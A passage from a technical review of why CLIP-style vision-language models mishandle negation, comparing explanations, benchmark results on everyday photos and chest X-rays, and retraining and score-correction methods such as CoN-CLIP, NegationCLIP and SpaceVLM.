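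The bag-of-words account, which later papers often give for CLIP's failure at negation, explains only some of its errors. A model that ignores word order can't tell "a dog but no cat" from "a cat but no dog", because both captions contain the same words. This can explain errors on hybrid captions, which affirm one object and deny another. But such a model could still give toaster photos a lower score for "kitchen, no toaster" than for "kitchen, toaster", because only the first caption contains "no". Explaining CLIP's failure on "no dog", which names only one object, also requires the fact that encoding "no" does very little to reduce the training loss.

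### Can one vector hold a denial?

Sammani and colleagues raise a rival explanation, that the problem may lie in CLIP's use of a single vector for each caption. If they are right, better training data would help only up to a point.

In support of this, they mention that larger and better models, such as ViT-H and SigLIP, have the same problem. Those models share the format, but they also learned from web captions with a similar loss, so their failure fits either explanation. ViT-L/14 provides some evidence against a lack of room, since its embeddings have 768 numbers instead of 512 and it does no better than the smaller CLIP on NegBench's multiple-choice questions.

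The Sentence Transformer is better evidence because, like CLIP, it gives each sentence a single vector, and it kept object and negation apart in Alhamoud and colleagues' plots. However, it only has to compare texts, while CLIP's vector also has to score correctly against photos.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, separated these two requirements for colours and other attributes. They used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue cylinder. When CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right 56 per cent of the time on one dataset and about 50 per cent on two others, which is close to chance.

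Koishigarina and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to identify the colour of a given object from either the caption embedding or the image embedding alone. On the first dataset, the classifiers were right on every caption and on 96 per cent of the images, compared with 12 per cent for guessing among eight colours. They could not have memorised the test combinations of colour and object, because none had appeared in training. With more objects in the scene, accuracy on captions stayed above 80 per cent.

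CLIP's image and caption embeddings each record which colour belongs to which object, but they do so in ways that don't align. A linear transformation of the caption embeddings, trained on captions with swapped attributes, made much of this information usable for matching captions to images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single vector cannot represent structure.

The experiment did not cover negation, and denials may be harder than colours. An image embedding can record that the cube is red, but nothing in particular leads it to record that there is no toaster. It only needs to represent "toaster" weakly, and the caption's vector then has to give a lower score the more strongly an image embedding represents "toaster". The control suggested in the previous section, a classifier that has to tell which of two objects a caption denies, would show whether the problem is again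 in matching the caption to the image. The weak signal that Alshehri and colleagues measured doesn't settle this, because they tested embeddings by how well they ranked photos.

The most direct test, changing the training captions while keeping the format, improves CLIP's scores on negation but has side effects that the next section covers. The evidence favours training as the main cause of the problem in short queries with one negation, though the format may still limit longer captions.

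### Models that use a language model for the text

LLaVA takes its image encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14 but processes the question with Vicuna, a language model. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it did much better than the CLIP models on all three of NegBench's everyday multiple-choice sets. CLIP's image encoder therefore passes on enough information to answer many of the questions. Alhamoud and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Vicuna, which learned from ordinary text, where negation is common.

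The comparison can't show whether the captions or the single vector causes the problem, because LLaVA differs from CLIP in both respects. It receives a separate vector for each patch of the picture, and it processes all four answers before choosing one. It can't replace CLIP in search because it would have to process the query together with every photo in the collection.

Processing the text with a language model doesn't remove the problem either. On Kamath and colleagues' attribute questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent, the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 scored 33.4 and 28.4 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 22.2 per cent. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 64.7 per cent.

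*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such models on a larger scale. GPT-4o rewrote questions about images to ask the opposite, so "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" Each question had two possible answers, with the right and wrong ones now swapped. Every model did much worse on the 7,379 resulting questions, scoring 29.7 points lower on average than on the originals. People got 89 per cent on a sample of 100, and most of their errors were on questions that needed specialist knowledge. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't describe current ones.

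With two options, a model that ignored "not" would choose the answer to the original question. It would be wrong on the negated version whenever it was right on the original. If $p$ is its accuracy on the original questions and $q$ is the share of questions on which it takes "not" into account, its expected accuracy on the negated ones is

$$q\,p + (1-q)(1-p)$$

This is a crude model, but it allows an estimate of $q$ from the two published scores:

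| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | Estimated $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.3 | 47.9 | 45 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3 | 40.3 | 30 |
| Cambrian-8B | 83.8 | 55.7 | 58 |
| Cambrian-13B | 83.6 | 50.3 | 50 |
| Cambrian-34B | 87.4 | 59.9 | 63 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2 | 72.7 | 77 |
| Molmo-72B | 87.5 | 74.5 | 83 |

All figures are percentages. Zhang and colleagues see a hint of a U-shape, in which accuracy on negated questions first falls as models grow and then recovers, as in the three Cambrian models. They explain that larger models get steadily better at the original questions, but only the largest become good at negation. Mid-sized models that ignore "not" do worse because they know the original answers. At $q$ = 30 per cent, for example, raising $p$ from 75 to 85 lowers the expected score from 40 to 36.

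This could explain a U-shape, but it doesn't fit the dips in the table. LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian lose 5 to 8 points on the negated questions between their first two sizes, while their scores on the original questions change by one point or less. The larger model in each pair ignored "not" more often. Models in the same family may also use different language models, so size may not be the reason.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training data matters here too, since only 1.1 per cent of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain "not". Kamath and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They estimate that real negations appear in about 1.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's training data and 3.2 per cent of the data for Molmo, another open model. The two 7-billion-parameter versions of Molmo scored 38.4 and 41.3 per cent on the attribute questions, but they also differ from LLaVA in many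 other ways.

### Chest X-ray reports, where denials are common

Radiologists routinely write down what they did not find. In *MIMIC-CXR*, a public collection of chest X-rays and their reports, the five most frequent reports in the training data are all negative findings, according to Ko and Park (2025) in *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic*. "No acute cardiopulmonary process" alone occurs 15,829 times. The five make up roughly 14 per cent of the 194,847 training examples, and many longer reports also contain negative findings. If CLIP failed at negation only because its captions seldom contained any, a CLIP-type model trained on these reports should handle it well.

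The best-known medical results are not a proper test of this. Alhamoud and colleagues had two medical models choose between two descriptions of a chest X-ray. In the control questions, both options named a condition. In the negation questions, the options were "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity". BioMedCLIP's accuracy was 15.8 points lower on the negation questions, and CONCH's was 33.2 points lower.

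CONCH, however, is a model for pathology, which uses images of tissue under a microscope, so chest X-rays are outside its field. BioMedCLIP learned from 15 million image-text pairs from scientific publications rather than radiology reports. The larger drop is therefore weak evidence about radiology models. The two kinds of question also differ in more than the negator. Abbasi and colleagues avoid this problem in their own chest X-ray benchmark by pairing each negated question with an affirmative version that replaces the negated phrase and keeps the structure, and two radiologists reviewed the results.

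Vu and Sheshappanavar tested CheXagent, a chest X-ray model from Stanford, on pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They ran 99 queries against 70 X-rays, half of which showed an effusion, and looked at the top 10 results for each query. The model did worst on negated queries and often returned X-rays with an effusion when the query was for X-rays without one. Retraining it on 230 X-rays, each paired with a description and an image of the opposite condition, improved retrieval on negated queries by nearly 15 per cent but slightly worsened it on affirmative ones.

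This is a small study of one condition. The checkpoint it lists has the same name as a public model trained on LAION-2B, so it isn't clear how many radiology reports its text encoder had learned from.

Ko and Park's experiments are the most useful here, because they trained a CLIP-type model on MIMIC reports and compared it with several others that learned from such reports. In their benchmark CXR-Align, a model has to choose between the true report for an X-ray and an altered copy. In one task, a language model removes a finding that the X-ray shows and the researchers insert a false denial, such as "No edema is seen." In the other, the finding is removed and nothing replaces it. Guessing would give 50 per cent on both. These are the scores on the 2,323 MIMIC items:

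| Model | True report or false denial | True report or omission |
|---|---|---|
| GLORIA | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| BioViL-T | 64.3 | 65.1 |
| CXR-CLIP | 78.3 | 73.6 |
| Ko and Park's plain CLIP | 75.4 | 72.4 |
| The same, with false denials added in training | 97.3 | 71.7 |
| Ko and Park's full method | 96.5 | 80.1 |

The plain model scores 75.4 per cent, well above chance, so it doesn't ignore "no". But it does only 3 points better with a false denial than with an omission, although denying edema is a much worse description of the X-ray than not mentioning it. The model seems to treat "No edema is seen." almost as if edema hadn't been mentioned. The loss encouraged the same dilution of the denied word in the kitchen example.

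The jump to 97.3 per cent after adding false denials to the training may not show that the model understands negation better, because the wrong report in this task is always the one with the extra denial. Ko and Park suspect that the model learned to avoid unnatural denials, so they included the omission task, where the score fell slightly after the same change in training.

#### "No" as a sign of a normal X-ray

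A second set of results shows more precisely what the report-trained models have learned. Ko and Park had them classify X-rays by comparing two descriptions, such as "There is pneumothorax" and "There is no pneumothorax" (a pneumothorax is air around the lung). The descriptions differ only in the negator, so the test measures whether the effect of "no" depends on the picture. The plain model reached an AUC of 74.3% and CXR-CLIP 85.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Alshehri and colleagues got 70% for everyday objects when they ranked photos by the change that "not" makes in OpenAI's CLIP. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the X-ray models clearly use "no" to classify images.

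For pneumonia, the plain model scored 81.2 with the descriptions "Findings suggesting pneumonia" and "No evidence of pneumonia". When the X-rays without pneumonia all showed some other abnormality, its score fell to 70.6, and CXR-CLIP's fell from 81.4 to 72.0. The models had therefore partly learned to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones, regardless of which finding the description denied.

In another test, the model had to recognise one condition as present and another as absent in each abnormal X-ray, and it passed only if it got both right. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Five published models scored between 11.5 and 23.3 per cent, mostly because they judged both conditions to be present. Ko and Park's full method reached 34.4 per cent.

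The loss gives the encoder little reason to learn which condition each "no" applies to. In radiology, many of the reports that contain "no" describe X-rays that are normal throughout, so an encoder can tell them from abnormal ones by linking "no" with a normal X-ray. To separate "effusion but no pneumothorax" from "pneumothorax but no effusion", it would have to work out which condition is absent, but the loss rewards this only when such reports share a batch.

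Repeated reports cause another problem, which affects web captions less. In a batch of 64, the size Ko and Park used, about five of the reports would be "No acute cardiopulmonary process". For each of those five X-rays, the loss treats the other four copies of the report as wrong answers, although they are identical to the right one. The model can do no better than give each copy a probability of one fifth, which leaves a loss of 1.6 per X-ray that training can't remove. The loss also keeps pushing these normal X-rays away from a description that fits them.

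Ko and Park's solution is to give partial credit for reports with a similar meaning instead of counting only one as right. Adding false denials to the training without this correction did little to improve ordinary classification, and they suspect the extra overlap in meaning was why. A false "No pneumothorax" for one X-ray accurately describes many others in the batch.

In their remaining experiment, they asked models to find the single normal report, "No active lung lesion", among 2,999 abnormal ones. CXR-CLIP succeeded for 0.7 per cent of normal X-rays and their own method for 3.1 per cent. Scores rose above 80 per cent after they added 130,000 normal X-rays to the training data, but every added X-ray had the same report the models were tested on, "No active lung lesion". The models may have learned to associate that whole sentence with normal X-rays, so the result doesn't show that they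 would do as well with a denial in different words.

"No" changes the scores more usefully in models trained on radiology reports, which supports the view that frequency matters. But frequency isn't enough, because these models often learned only that "no" means "normal", which was sufficient to tell their training reports apart.

### What a wrong match means in clinical search

Alhamoud and colleagues give the example of a radiologist searching an archive for X-rays showing "bilateral consolidation with no evidence of pneumonia". Consolidation means that fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Pneumonia is a common cause, so a system that matches on the named conditions would tend to return the pneumonia cases that the query excludes. *CXR-Retrieve* (2026) therefore counts an X-ray as correct only if it meets every condition in the query, including the negative ones. On an ordinary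 retrieval score, an X-ray with the right consolidation but unwanted pneumonia could still count as nearly correct.

The consequences depend on how people use the search results. Someone looking for comparison cases loses some time but can discard the wrong ones at a glance. If a researcher uses the query "no pleural effusion" to assemble a healthy comparison group, the group will include patients with an effusion, and there might be nobody checking each image.

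Mishandling negation is riskiest in diagnosis. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes how CheXzero, a CLIP-type model trained on X-rays and reports, diagnoses a disease by comparing the X-ray with a positive and a negative description. The diagnosis depends entirely on how much the negation changes the score. If "no effusion" scores too high on an X-ray with an effusion, the system reports a sick patient as healthy. The opposite error sends a healthy patient for further tests.

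Ko and Park want models to recognise normal X-rays so that radiologists can spend less time on them, but a false "normal" could delay an urgent case. A model that mainly links "no" with a normal-looking X-ray would be most likely to fail on patients with several conditions, where the doctor needs to know which are present and which are not. None of these studies measured harm to patients, so it is unknown how often radiologists would miss such errors.

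## Retraining the text encoder on negated captions

If CLIP neglects "no" because its training captions gave it little reason to learn the word, further training on captions with informative denials should help. Several research groups have tried this by fine-tuning, which means taking OpenAI's finished model and continuing its training on new captions. Five of the resulting models appear in most comparisons:

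| Model | New captions | Is the denial true of the photo? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegCLIP | COCO captions with words swapped | No deliberate denials | Contrastive, with swapped captions and similar photos in each batch |
| CoN-CLIP | A language model denies something the photo shows | No | Contrastive, with negated captions as wrong answers and extra photos |
| CLIP-CC12M | A language model adds an absent object, and a detector checks the photo | Yes, with false denials as wrong answers | Contrastive plus multiple choice |
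| NegationCLIP | A language model adds something the photo lacks | Yes | Ordinary contrastive |
| TNG-CLIP | A template denies a noun from a similar photo's caption | Usually, but nothing checks it | Contrastive from caption to photo, random targets from photo to caption |

The third column matters because "a beach without a dog" can be the wrong caption for a photo of a dog on a beach or the right one for a photo of an empty beach. Xu calls these cases presence-based and absence-based negation, and trains Omni-NegCLIP with a separate loss for each.

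CoN-CLIP, NegationCLIP and TNG-CLIP keep the image encoder frozen, so any improvement has to come from the text embeddings. This makes them cleaner tests of the missing-data explanation.

### What CoN-CLIP learned from false denials

Singh and colleagues trained CoN-CLIP on 188,246 items from their CC-Neg dataset, where the negated caption is always false for its photo. They added a second photo that should roughly fit the negated caption, such as a building without a sunset. On 40,000 held-out items, the share where the model scored the true caption above the negated one rose from 65.7 to 99.7 per cent.

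CoN-CLIP seems to have come close to rejecting every caption with a negator, which is enough to pass this test. In the first of the three parts of its loss, negated captions appear only as wrong answers. Every negated caption in a batch of 256 items counts as wrong for every original photo. The easiest way to lower this part of the loss is to move all captions with a negator away from the photos, whatever the negator applies to. Training on this part alone gave a score of 99.76 per cent, so the second photos added nothing to the score.

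Alhamoud and colleagues plotted the embeddings of CoN-CLIP, the model retrained by Singh and colleagues, and found that negated captions for different objects get nearly the same vector. Hybrid captions, such as "flowers but not cats", also cluster together. Alhamoud's team attributes this to training captions that all follow a single hybrid pattern. Park and colleagues attribute it to the photos, because Singh's team wrote each negated caption first and then searched for a similar picture, which may not match the caption.

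This collapse severely harms image search. If "a kitchen with no fridge" and "a street sign missing pedestrians" have almost the same embedding, they retrieve almost the same photos. Sammani and colleagues show that CoN-CLIP returns pictures of a toilet for the kitchen query. On their short queries, the model judge accepted its top result 30.7 per cent of the time, compared with 44.9 per cent for the original CLIP. On their ten queries about unusual pictures, it never ranked a correct picture in the top three.

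In *TNG-CLIP*'s multiple-choice results, CoN-CLIP scores 0.05 per cent when the right answer is affirmative and 36.7 per cent when it is negated. This pattern could arise if negated captions collapse to a common point that is closer to the photos than the affirmative captions are. CoN-CLIP would then never choose an affirmative caption and would pick blindly among the two or three options with a negator, scoring between 33 and 50 per cent when the right answer is negated. Sammani and colleagues found the reverse in search, where negated queries scored lower than any ordinary query. It is unsettled whether the common point is closer to photos than ordinary captions are, because caption wording may shift it and *TNG-CLIP*'s scores for plain CLIP are out of line with other measurements.

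Singh and colleagues believe that CoN-CLIP's understanding of negation carries over to new prompts. They classified photos with captions such as "this is not a photo of a cat", one for each class. Only one of these captions is false for a given photo, so a model that understands "not" should never choose it. Averaged over eight image datasets, CLIP chose it only 0.98 points less often than it chose the right class with ordinary prompts. For CoN-CLIP, the difference was 62.03 points. CoN-CLIP's accuracy with ordinary prompts is about 74 per cent, so it still chose the false caption about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. The collapse is therefore incomplete, and the differences between negated captions still favour the object being negated.

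### NegationCLIP's true denials

Park and colleagues started from photos instead, and wrote captions to fit them. Their first pipeline adds a missing object. For a COCO photo with the caption "A man holding a cat near a white cake", it works like this:

1. A language model, Llama 3, receives only the caption and names something that would probably be in the picture, such as candles.
2. LLaVA, which can look at the photo, answers whether there are candles in it.
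3. If the answer is no, Llama 3 rewrites the caption as "A man holding a cat near a white cake with no candles".

The second pipeline uses VQAv2, a collection of questions and answers about photos, and keeps only questions whose answer is "no". For the same photo, the question "Is the cat sleeping?" produces the caption "A man holding a not-sleeping cat near a white cake". These captions negate actions and properties as well as objects. The first pipeline produced 147,000 pairs and the second 82,000.

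The table gives results for the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 as percentages. VALSE covers only whether an object exists, while the negations in NegRefCOCOg are more varied.

| Training captions | VALSE | NegRefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 66.9 | 57.3 |
| First pipeline, with random absent objects | 76.4 | 60.2 |
| First pipeline, with plausible absent objects | 77.5 | 60.2 |
| Second pipeline | 76.0 | 62.3 |
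| Both pipelines | 79.6 | 63.0 |

NegationCLIP made these gains without getting worse at ordinary image classification. Its accuracy at sorting photos into 1,000 categories hardly changed, from 73.4 to 73.9 per cent.

Retraining improved the VALSE score by more than twice as much as the NegRefCOCOg score, removing 38 per cent of the errors on the first test and 13 per cent on the second. This suggests that the encoder learns to negate an object more easily than an attribute or an action, perhaps because "no candles" only requires weakening one noun, while "a not-sleeping cat" requires keeping the cat and weakening only the sleeping. The second pipeline, which includes captions like "a not-sleeping cat", also helps more on NegRefCOCOg than the first does.

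But the evidence for this is thin. The two pipelines differ by only nine of the 440 phrases in NegRefCOCOg, and they tie when the model is ViT-B/16. More than half of the phrases negate the existence of an object, so the lower score can't be due only to phrases that negate attributes and actions. Scoring the retrained model separately on each kind of phrase, as Pokhrel and colleagues did for the original CLIP, would show which kinds account for the lower score.

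Negating plausible objects instead of random ones matters more in the smaller ViT-B/32, where plausible objects give 80.2 per cent on VALSE and random ones give 73.8. We would expect plausible objects to work better under the contrastive loss, because "with no whale" helps to pick out a kitchen photo only if the batch has another kitchen photo with a whale in it.

Some of the improvement may be unrelated to negation. On ordinary COCO captions, NegationCLIP's recall at 5 rose from 60.0 to 72.8 per cent, as large a gain as on VALSE. Its training captions came from COCO, and so do the photos in NegRefCOCOg. A control for this is a copy of CLIP given the same extra training on the plain captions.

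### How much plain captions achieve

Alhamoud and colleagues ran that control for their own model. They started from CC12M, about 10 million web images with captions. LLaMA 3.1 listed the objects in each caption and proposed others that would fit the scene, and an object detector checked which were in the image. LLaMA 3.1 then wrote three new captions per image that mention something absent, about 30 million in total. A second set, of about 40 million captions, gives each image one correct caption and three hard negatives.

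The first set goes into the ordinary contrastive loss. The second uses a multiple-choice loss, which rewards the model for scoring the correct caption above the other three. The two are combined with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCQ}}$$

These are the NegBench results on COCO, again in per cent:

| Extra training on | Recall at 5, original captions | Recall at 5, negated captions | Multiple choice |
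|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original CLIP) | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Plain CC12M captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Captions with true denials | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| True denials and multiple choice | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Training on captions with true denials, which correctly say what is absent from the image, raised retrieval with negated captions by 9.8 points. Training on plain captions had already raised it by 6.5, so about a third of the gain comes from the denials. The denials also cut the gap between original and negated captions from 6.8 points to 0.7. The model could have narrowed the gap just by giving less weight to the denied noun, since deleting the negated phrase from the query has a similar effect.

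The multiple-choice results are better evidence that the negated captions taught CLIP something. On that test, training on plain captions lowered the model's score, and training on true negated captions put it 12.6 points above the plain-caption control.

The multiple-choice loss raises the score further but worsens retrieval. Even at a weight of 1 per cent ($\alpha = 0.99$), it added 7 points on the questions and lowered ordinary recall by 4 points. Retrieval with negated captions fell below the plain-caption control. The training questions have the same format as the test, with one right caption and three close variants, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. Later papers use the version trained with the multiple-choice loss as the main comparison, under the name CLIP-CC12M or a variant of it.

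### TNG-CLIP and denials borrowed from the same batch

Writing tens of millions of captions with a language model takes a lot of computation. TNG-CLIP instead builds its negated captions during training, which adds only 2.5 per cent to the training time. For each photo in a batch of 128, the program finds the most similar other photo. It takes a noun from the second photo's caption that is far in meaning from the words in the first photo's caption, and inserts it into one of 46 templates. This produces captions such as "There is a dog playing a ball, but not a boy around." Nobody checks the new caption against the photo, which could show a boy that the original caption left out.

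With this design, the batch includes the photo with the boy, which resembles the dog photo, so the negation helps to tell the two apart. The negated noun also changes from one pass through the data to the next. *TNG-CLIP* reports that fixing the captions in advance lowered average accuracy over ten runs from 51.6 to 49.5 per cent.

A second kind of caption negates the whole caption of another, randomly chosen photo, and the loss treats it as the correct description of the current one. For example, "There is no dog playing a ball" might become the target for a kitchen photo, although it is just as true of nearly every other photo in the batch. The original CLIP matches this caption to the dog photo, so the loss is high at first. Once the caption matches all 128 photos equally well, the loss is 4.852, the natural logarithm of 128. Rejecting the dog photo altogether would lower it only to 4.844.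 Training on these captions therefore strongly pushes the model to stop favoring the dog photo, but barely pushes it to rank that photo below the others.

The photo-to-caption half of the loss uses a caption drawn at random from the batch as its target. Averaged over many draws, this rewards the model for giving all captions equal probability, so it restrains the other half. The researchers justify the random targets as protection against overfitting, and retrieval got much worse when they removed the randomness.

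Among the models built on ViT-B/32, TNG-CLIP has the best VALSE score at 81.6 per cent, compared with 80.2 for NegationCLIP and 76.2 for CLIP-CC12M. On NegBench's COCO questions, TNG-CLIP scores 52.5 per cent and CLIP-CC12M 46.9. However, Alhamoud and colleagues measured 54.4 for what appears to be the same CLIP-CC12M model, so the ranking is more useful than the exact scores.

### What the model judges found

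Sammani and colleagues also evaluated the retrained models with their model judges. The table gives percentages for each model's top-ranked photos, based on the largest judge's judgments. The first three columns use NegBench captions, and the last uses the short SimpleNeg queries.

| Model (ViT-B/32) | Fits the scene | Fits and lacks the object | Share of fitting photos that lack it | SimpleNeg, fits and lacks |
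|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 47.2 | 40.3 | 85 | 44.9 |
| CoN-CLIP | 47.2 | 41.6 | 88 | 30.7 |
| CLIP-CC12M | 49.9 | 43.8 | 88 | 53.1 |
| NegCLIP | 62.0 | 53.1 | 86 | 46.0 |

On the NegBench captions, CoN-CLIP and CLIP-CC12M score only 1 to 4 points higher than the original CLIP. NegCLIP scores much higher, at 53.1 per cent, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed it to handle word order, not negation. (The "Neg" refers to hard negatives.) Sammani and colleagues attribute its lead to the variety of its training contrasts, which they say include negation.

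Familiarity with COCO is at least as good an explanation. NegCLIP was trained on COCO captions, and NegBench uses COCO photos. On ordinary COCO captions, NegCLIP's recall at 5 is 68.7 per cent and that of the ViT-B/32 version of NegationCLIP is 68.0. Both models were trained on COCO, but their added captions are entirely different. The third column also supports this explanation, since NegCLIP does no better there than the others.

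Short queries give the models less of the scene to match, and the models rank differently on them. CLIP-CC12M gains 8 points over the original, while NegCLIP gains only 1. CoN-CLIP falls far behind, presumably because a short query has little besides the negated phrase to keep its embedding away from the common point. Training on true denials helps with the kind of query people type, but almost half of the top results still fail.

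### The denials that retraining leaves unsolved

In *HANCLIP*, Le, Durrant and colleagues (2026) made a smaller attempt that took less compute and, unusually, used double negation. They took 20,000 photos from CC-Neg, each with a true caption and a false negated one, and rewrote the true captions with templates such as "It is not true that not …" or "There is no doubt that …". Both captions in each pair now contain a negation, so its presence no longer gives away the false one, as it did in CoN-CLIP's data. They trained small matrices added to both encoders instead of changing all the weights.

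One of their two losses compares distances in a curved (hyperbolic) space, where distances grow quickly towards the edge. The other uses angles. If $P$ is the embedding of the true caption, $P'$ that of its double negation and $N$ that of the false denial, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{angle}} = \mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos(\overrightarrow{NP},\overrightarrow{NP'})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\overrightarrow{P'N},\overrightarrow{P'P})\big]$$

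The first term is small when the two true captions lie in the same direction from the false one. The second is small when the false caption and the original lie in different directions from the double negation.

Le and colleagues' tests on NegBench's COCO questions, all with ViT-B/32, separate the three kinds of correct answer:

| Model | Affirmative | Hybrid | Negated | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
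| Original CLIP | 69.2 | 39.5 | 6.9 | 39.4 |
| CLIP with HANCLIP training | 62.4 | 43.4 | 10.9 | 39.6 |
| NegCLIP | 47.2 | 16.4 | 14.8 | 26.5 |
| CLIP-CC12M | 73.0 | 56.4 | 34.1 | 55.0 |
| NegCLIP with the same CC12M training | 80.2 | 60.1 | 27.9 | 56.8 |

HANCLIP barely changes the overall score, and accuracy on negated answers stays well below the 25 per cent that guessing would give. Le and colleagues argue that hybrid captions are easier to improve because they name something visible. Their figures support this for two CLIP variants built for longer captions, but in all three sizes of CLIP itself, negated answers gained at least as much as hybrid ones. A simpler reason may be that HANCLIP was never trained on a correct caption such as "there is no cat". In the 20,000 training items, every denial of something specific is false, and the double negations only affirm what the photo shows.

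A shortage of negated captions can't explain CLIP-CC12M's errors, because it was trained on millions of captions that correctly say something is absent, and on the same kind of question. Its overall accuracy is 16 points higher than the original CLIP's, but it gets only a third of the negated answers right. This is still progress, because a model that only applied a fixed penalty for "not" would get none of them right. TNG-CLIP does slightly better on these questions, scoring 44.7 per cent against 41.7 for CLIP-CC12M in the same test.

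In *Seeing what's not there* (ICLR 2026), Aggarwal, More and colleagues take such results as a reason to stop relying on retraining. They object that it requires a lot of computation, can make a model worse at general tasks and still leaves negation only partly learned. Their method uses rules to find the negated phrase in the caption, then arithmetic to remove that phrase's meaning from the caption's embedding, without changing CLIP's weights.

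According to the abstract of *Seeing What's Not There*, this correction raised CLIP's accuracy on NegBench's multiple-choice questions from 25.5 to 67.0 per cent. It raised the accuracy of a NegCLIP already trained on negated captions from 54.0 to 66.2 per cent. With the correction applied, the retrained model was no better than the original, so retraining gave no further gain on these questions.

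The corrected caption is still a single vector, so CLIP's format allows better handling of negation than any of these retrained encoders achieved. However, the correction relies on rules to identify which words the caption denies, and these rules fail on sentences such as "A large, decorative, but clearly not present, table" and on denials that contain no negator. A retrained encoder has to find the denied phrase by itself and reverse its effect on the score. Training on millions of true denials has taught the encoder to give the denied noun less weight, but not yet to reliably lower the score of "no cat" when the image shows a cat.

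## Correcting the score while the encoder stays fixed

Several recent methods handle negation outside the encoder, without changing CLIP's weights. They rely on CLIP being good at matching plain descriptions to photos. Each splits a caption into what it affirms and what it denies, uses CLIP to score the photo against both parts as positive phrases, and combines the scores so that a match with the denied object lowers the photo's final score.

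### The kitchen query in two parts

Suppose a collection has two kitchen photos, one with a toaster and one without, and the query is "a kitchen with no toaster". The similarities below are invented.

| Photo | Plain CLIP, whole caption | "a kitchen" | "a toaster" | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with toaster | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.285 |
| Kitchen without toaster | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.299 |

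The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{kitchen}} - 0.3\,(s_{\text{toaster}} - 0.21)$$

where 0.21 is a reference value. A similarity to "a toaster" above it suggests that the photo shows one, and a similarity below it suggests that it doesn't. The weight of 0.3 and the reference are close to those that Negation-Aware Evidence Scoring (NAES), the method of Pokhrel and colleagues, uses with OpenAI's CLIP.

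Plain CLIP ranks the photo with the toaster first. Searching for only "a kitchen" narrows the gap, but that photo still ranks first because it matches "a kitchen" slightly better. Subtracting the toaster score reverses the order. *Know-Thy-Not* describes dropping the phrase as only diluting the toaster, and subtracting its score as rejecting it.

A photo of a beach has no toaster either, so the same correction would raise its score. NAES limits this by multiplying the correction by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks when the photo matches the affirmed part poorly.

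### SpaceVLM: close to one phrase, away from another

SpaceVLM uses a language model to split the caption into phrases, here "kitchen" and "toaster", and treats each phrase's embedding as the centre of a circular cap on the sphere of embeddings. A cosine threshold $t$ sets the size of both caps. The caption should match images inside the "kitchen" cap and outside the "toaster" cap. SpaceVLM scores each photo by its similarity to the centre of that region, with the centre measured along the arc between the two phrases' embeddings.

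If $\theta$ is the angle between the phrase embeddings $e_a$ (affirmed) and $e_n$ (denied), and $\alpha = \arccos(t)$ is the radius of a cap, that centre is

$$\hat d = \frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_a - \frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_n$$

The main equation in *SpaceVLM* has a plus sign between the terms, but the paper's pseudocode has the minus sign that the geometry requires. If the two phrases have a cosine of 0.9 and the threshold is also 0.9, the result is $1.44\,e_a - 0.51\,e_n$. The kitchen with a toaster then scores 0.297 and the other kitchen scores 0.324, which is the right order.

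When the phrases are so far apart that their caps don't overlap, the formula gives the denied phrase a positive weight, which moves the query towards the toaster instead of away from it. With a threshold of 0.95, this happens when the cosine between the phrases falls below about 0.80.

*SpaceVLM* also claims to prove that no single vector can represent "not a cat" by scoring all other photos above all cat photos by some margin, but the proof only rules out a positive cut-off between the two groups. A negative cut-off would still work. If cat photos have a similarity of at least 0.25 to some vector and other photos at most 0.20, the opposite vector gives cats at most −0.25 and the rest at least −0.20. The paper's own method also ends up with a single vector per caption.

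On NegBench's multiple-choice questions about COCO photos, SpaceVLM raised the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from 39.2 to 66.3 per cent. Accuracy on negated answers rose from 6.6 to 71.8 per cent, but accuracy on hybrid answers rose only from 38.4 to 50.0 per cent. The researchers had fine-tuned their caption splitter, a version of Mistral-7B, on small subsets of NegBench's own data, so it had been trained on sentences in the test's style. They also tuned the threshold for each dataset, although accuracy varied by only about 3 points across thresholds from 0.90 to 0.95.

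Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Matters*, extended SpaceVLM by also subtracting each image's similarity to the denied object. A language model grades the negation as strong ("no"), moderate ("lacks") or weak ("appears absent"), which sets the weight of the subtraction at 0.45, 0.30 or 0.15. On negated searches of video clips, the right clip was in the top five 53.0 per cent of the time, up from 49.4 with SpaceVLM. On COCO photos, the figure was 54.9 per cent, compared with 55.1 with SpaceVLM. The extra subtraction makes little difference there because few COCO photos that fit a query also show the denied object.

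### Know-Thy-Not: a separate penalty for the denied object

*Know-Thy-Not* argues that contrastive training cannot teach a text encoder to reject an object. Photos that match "a cat without a dog" contain no dog, so pulling the caption's embedding towards them gives no information about how strongly it should point away from dogs, and the best weight for "dog" is zero.

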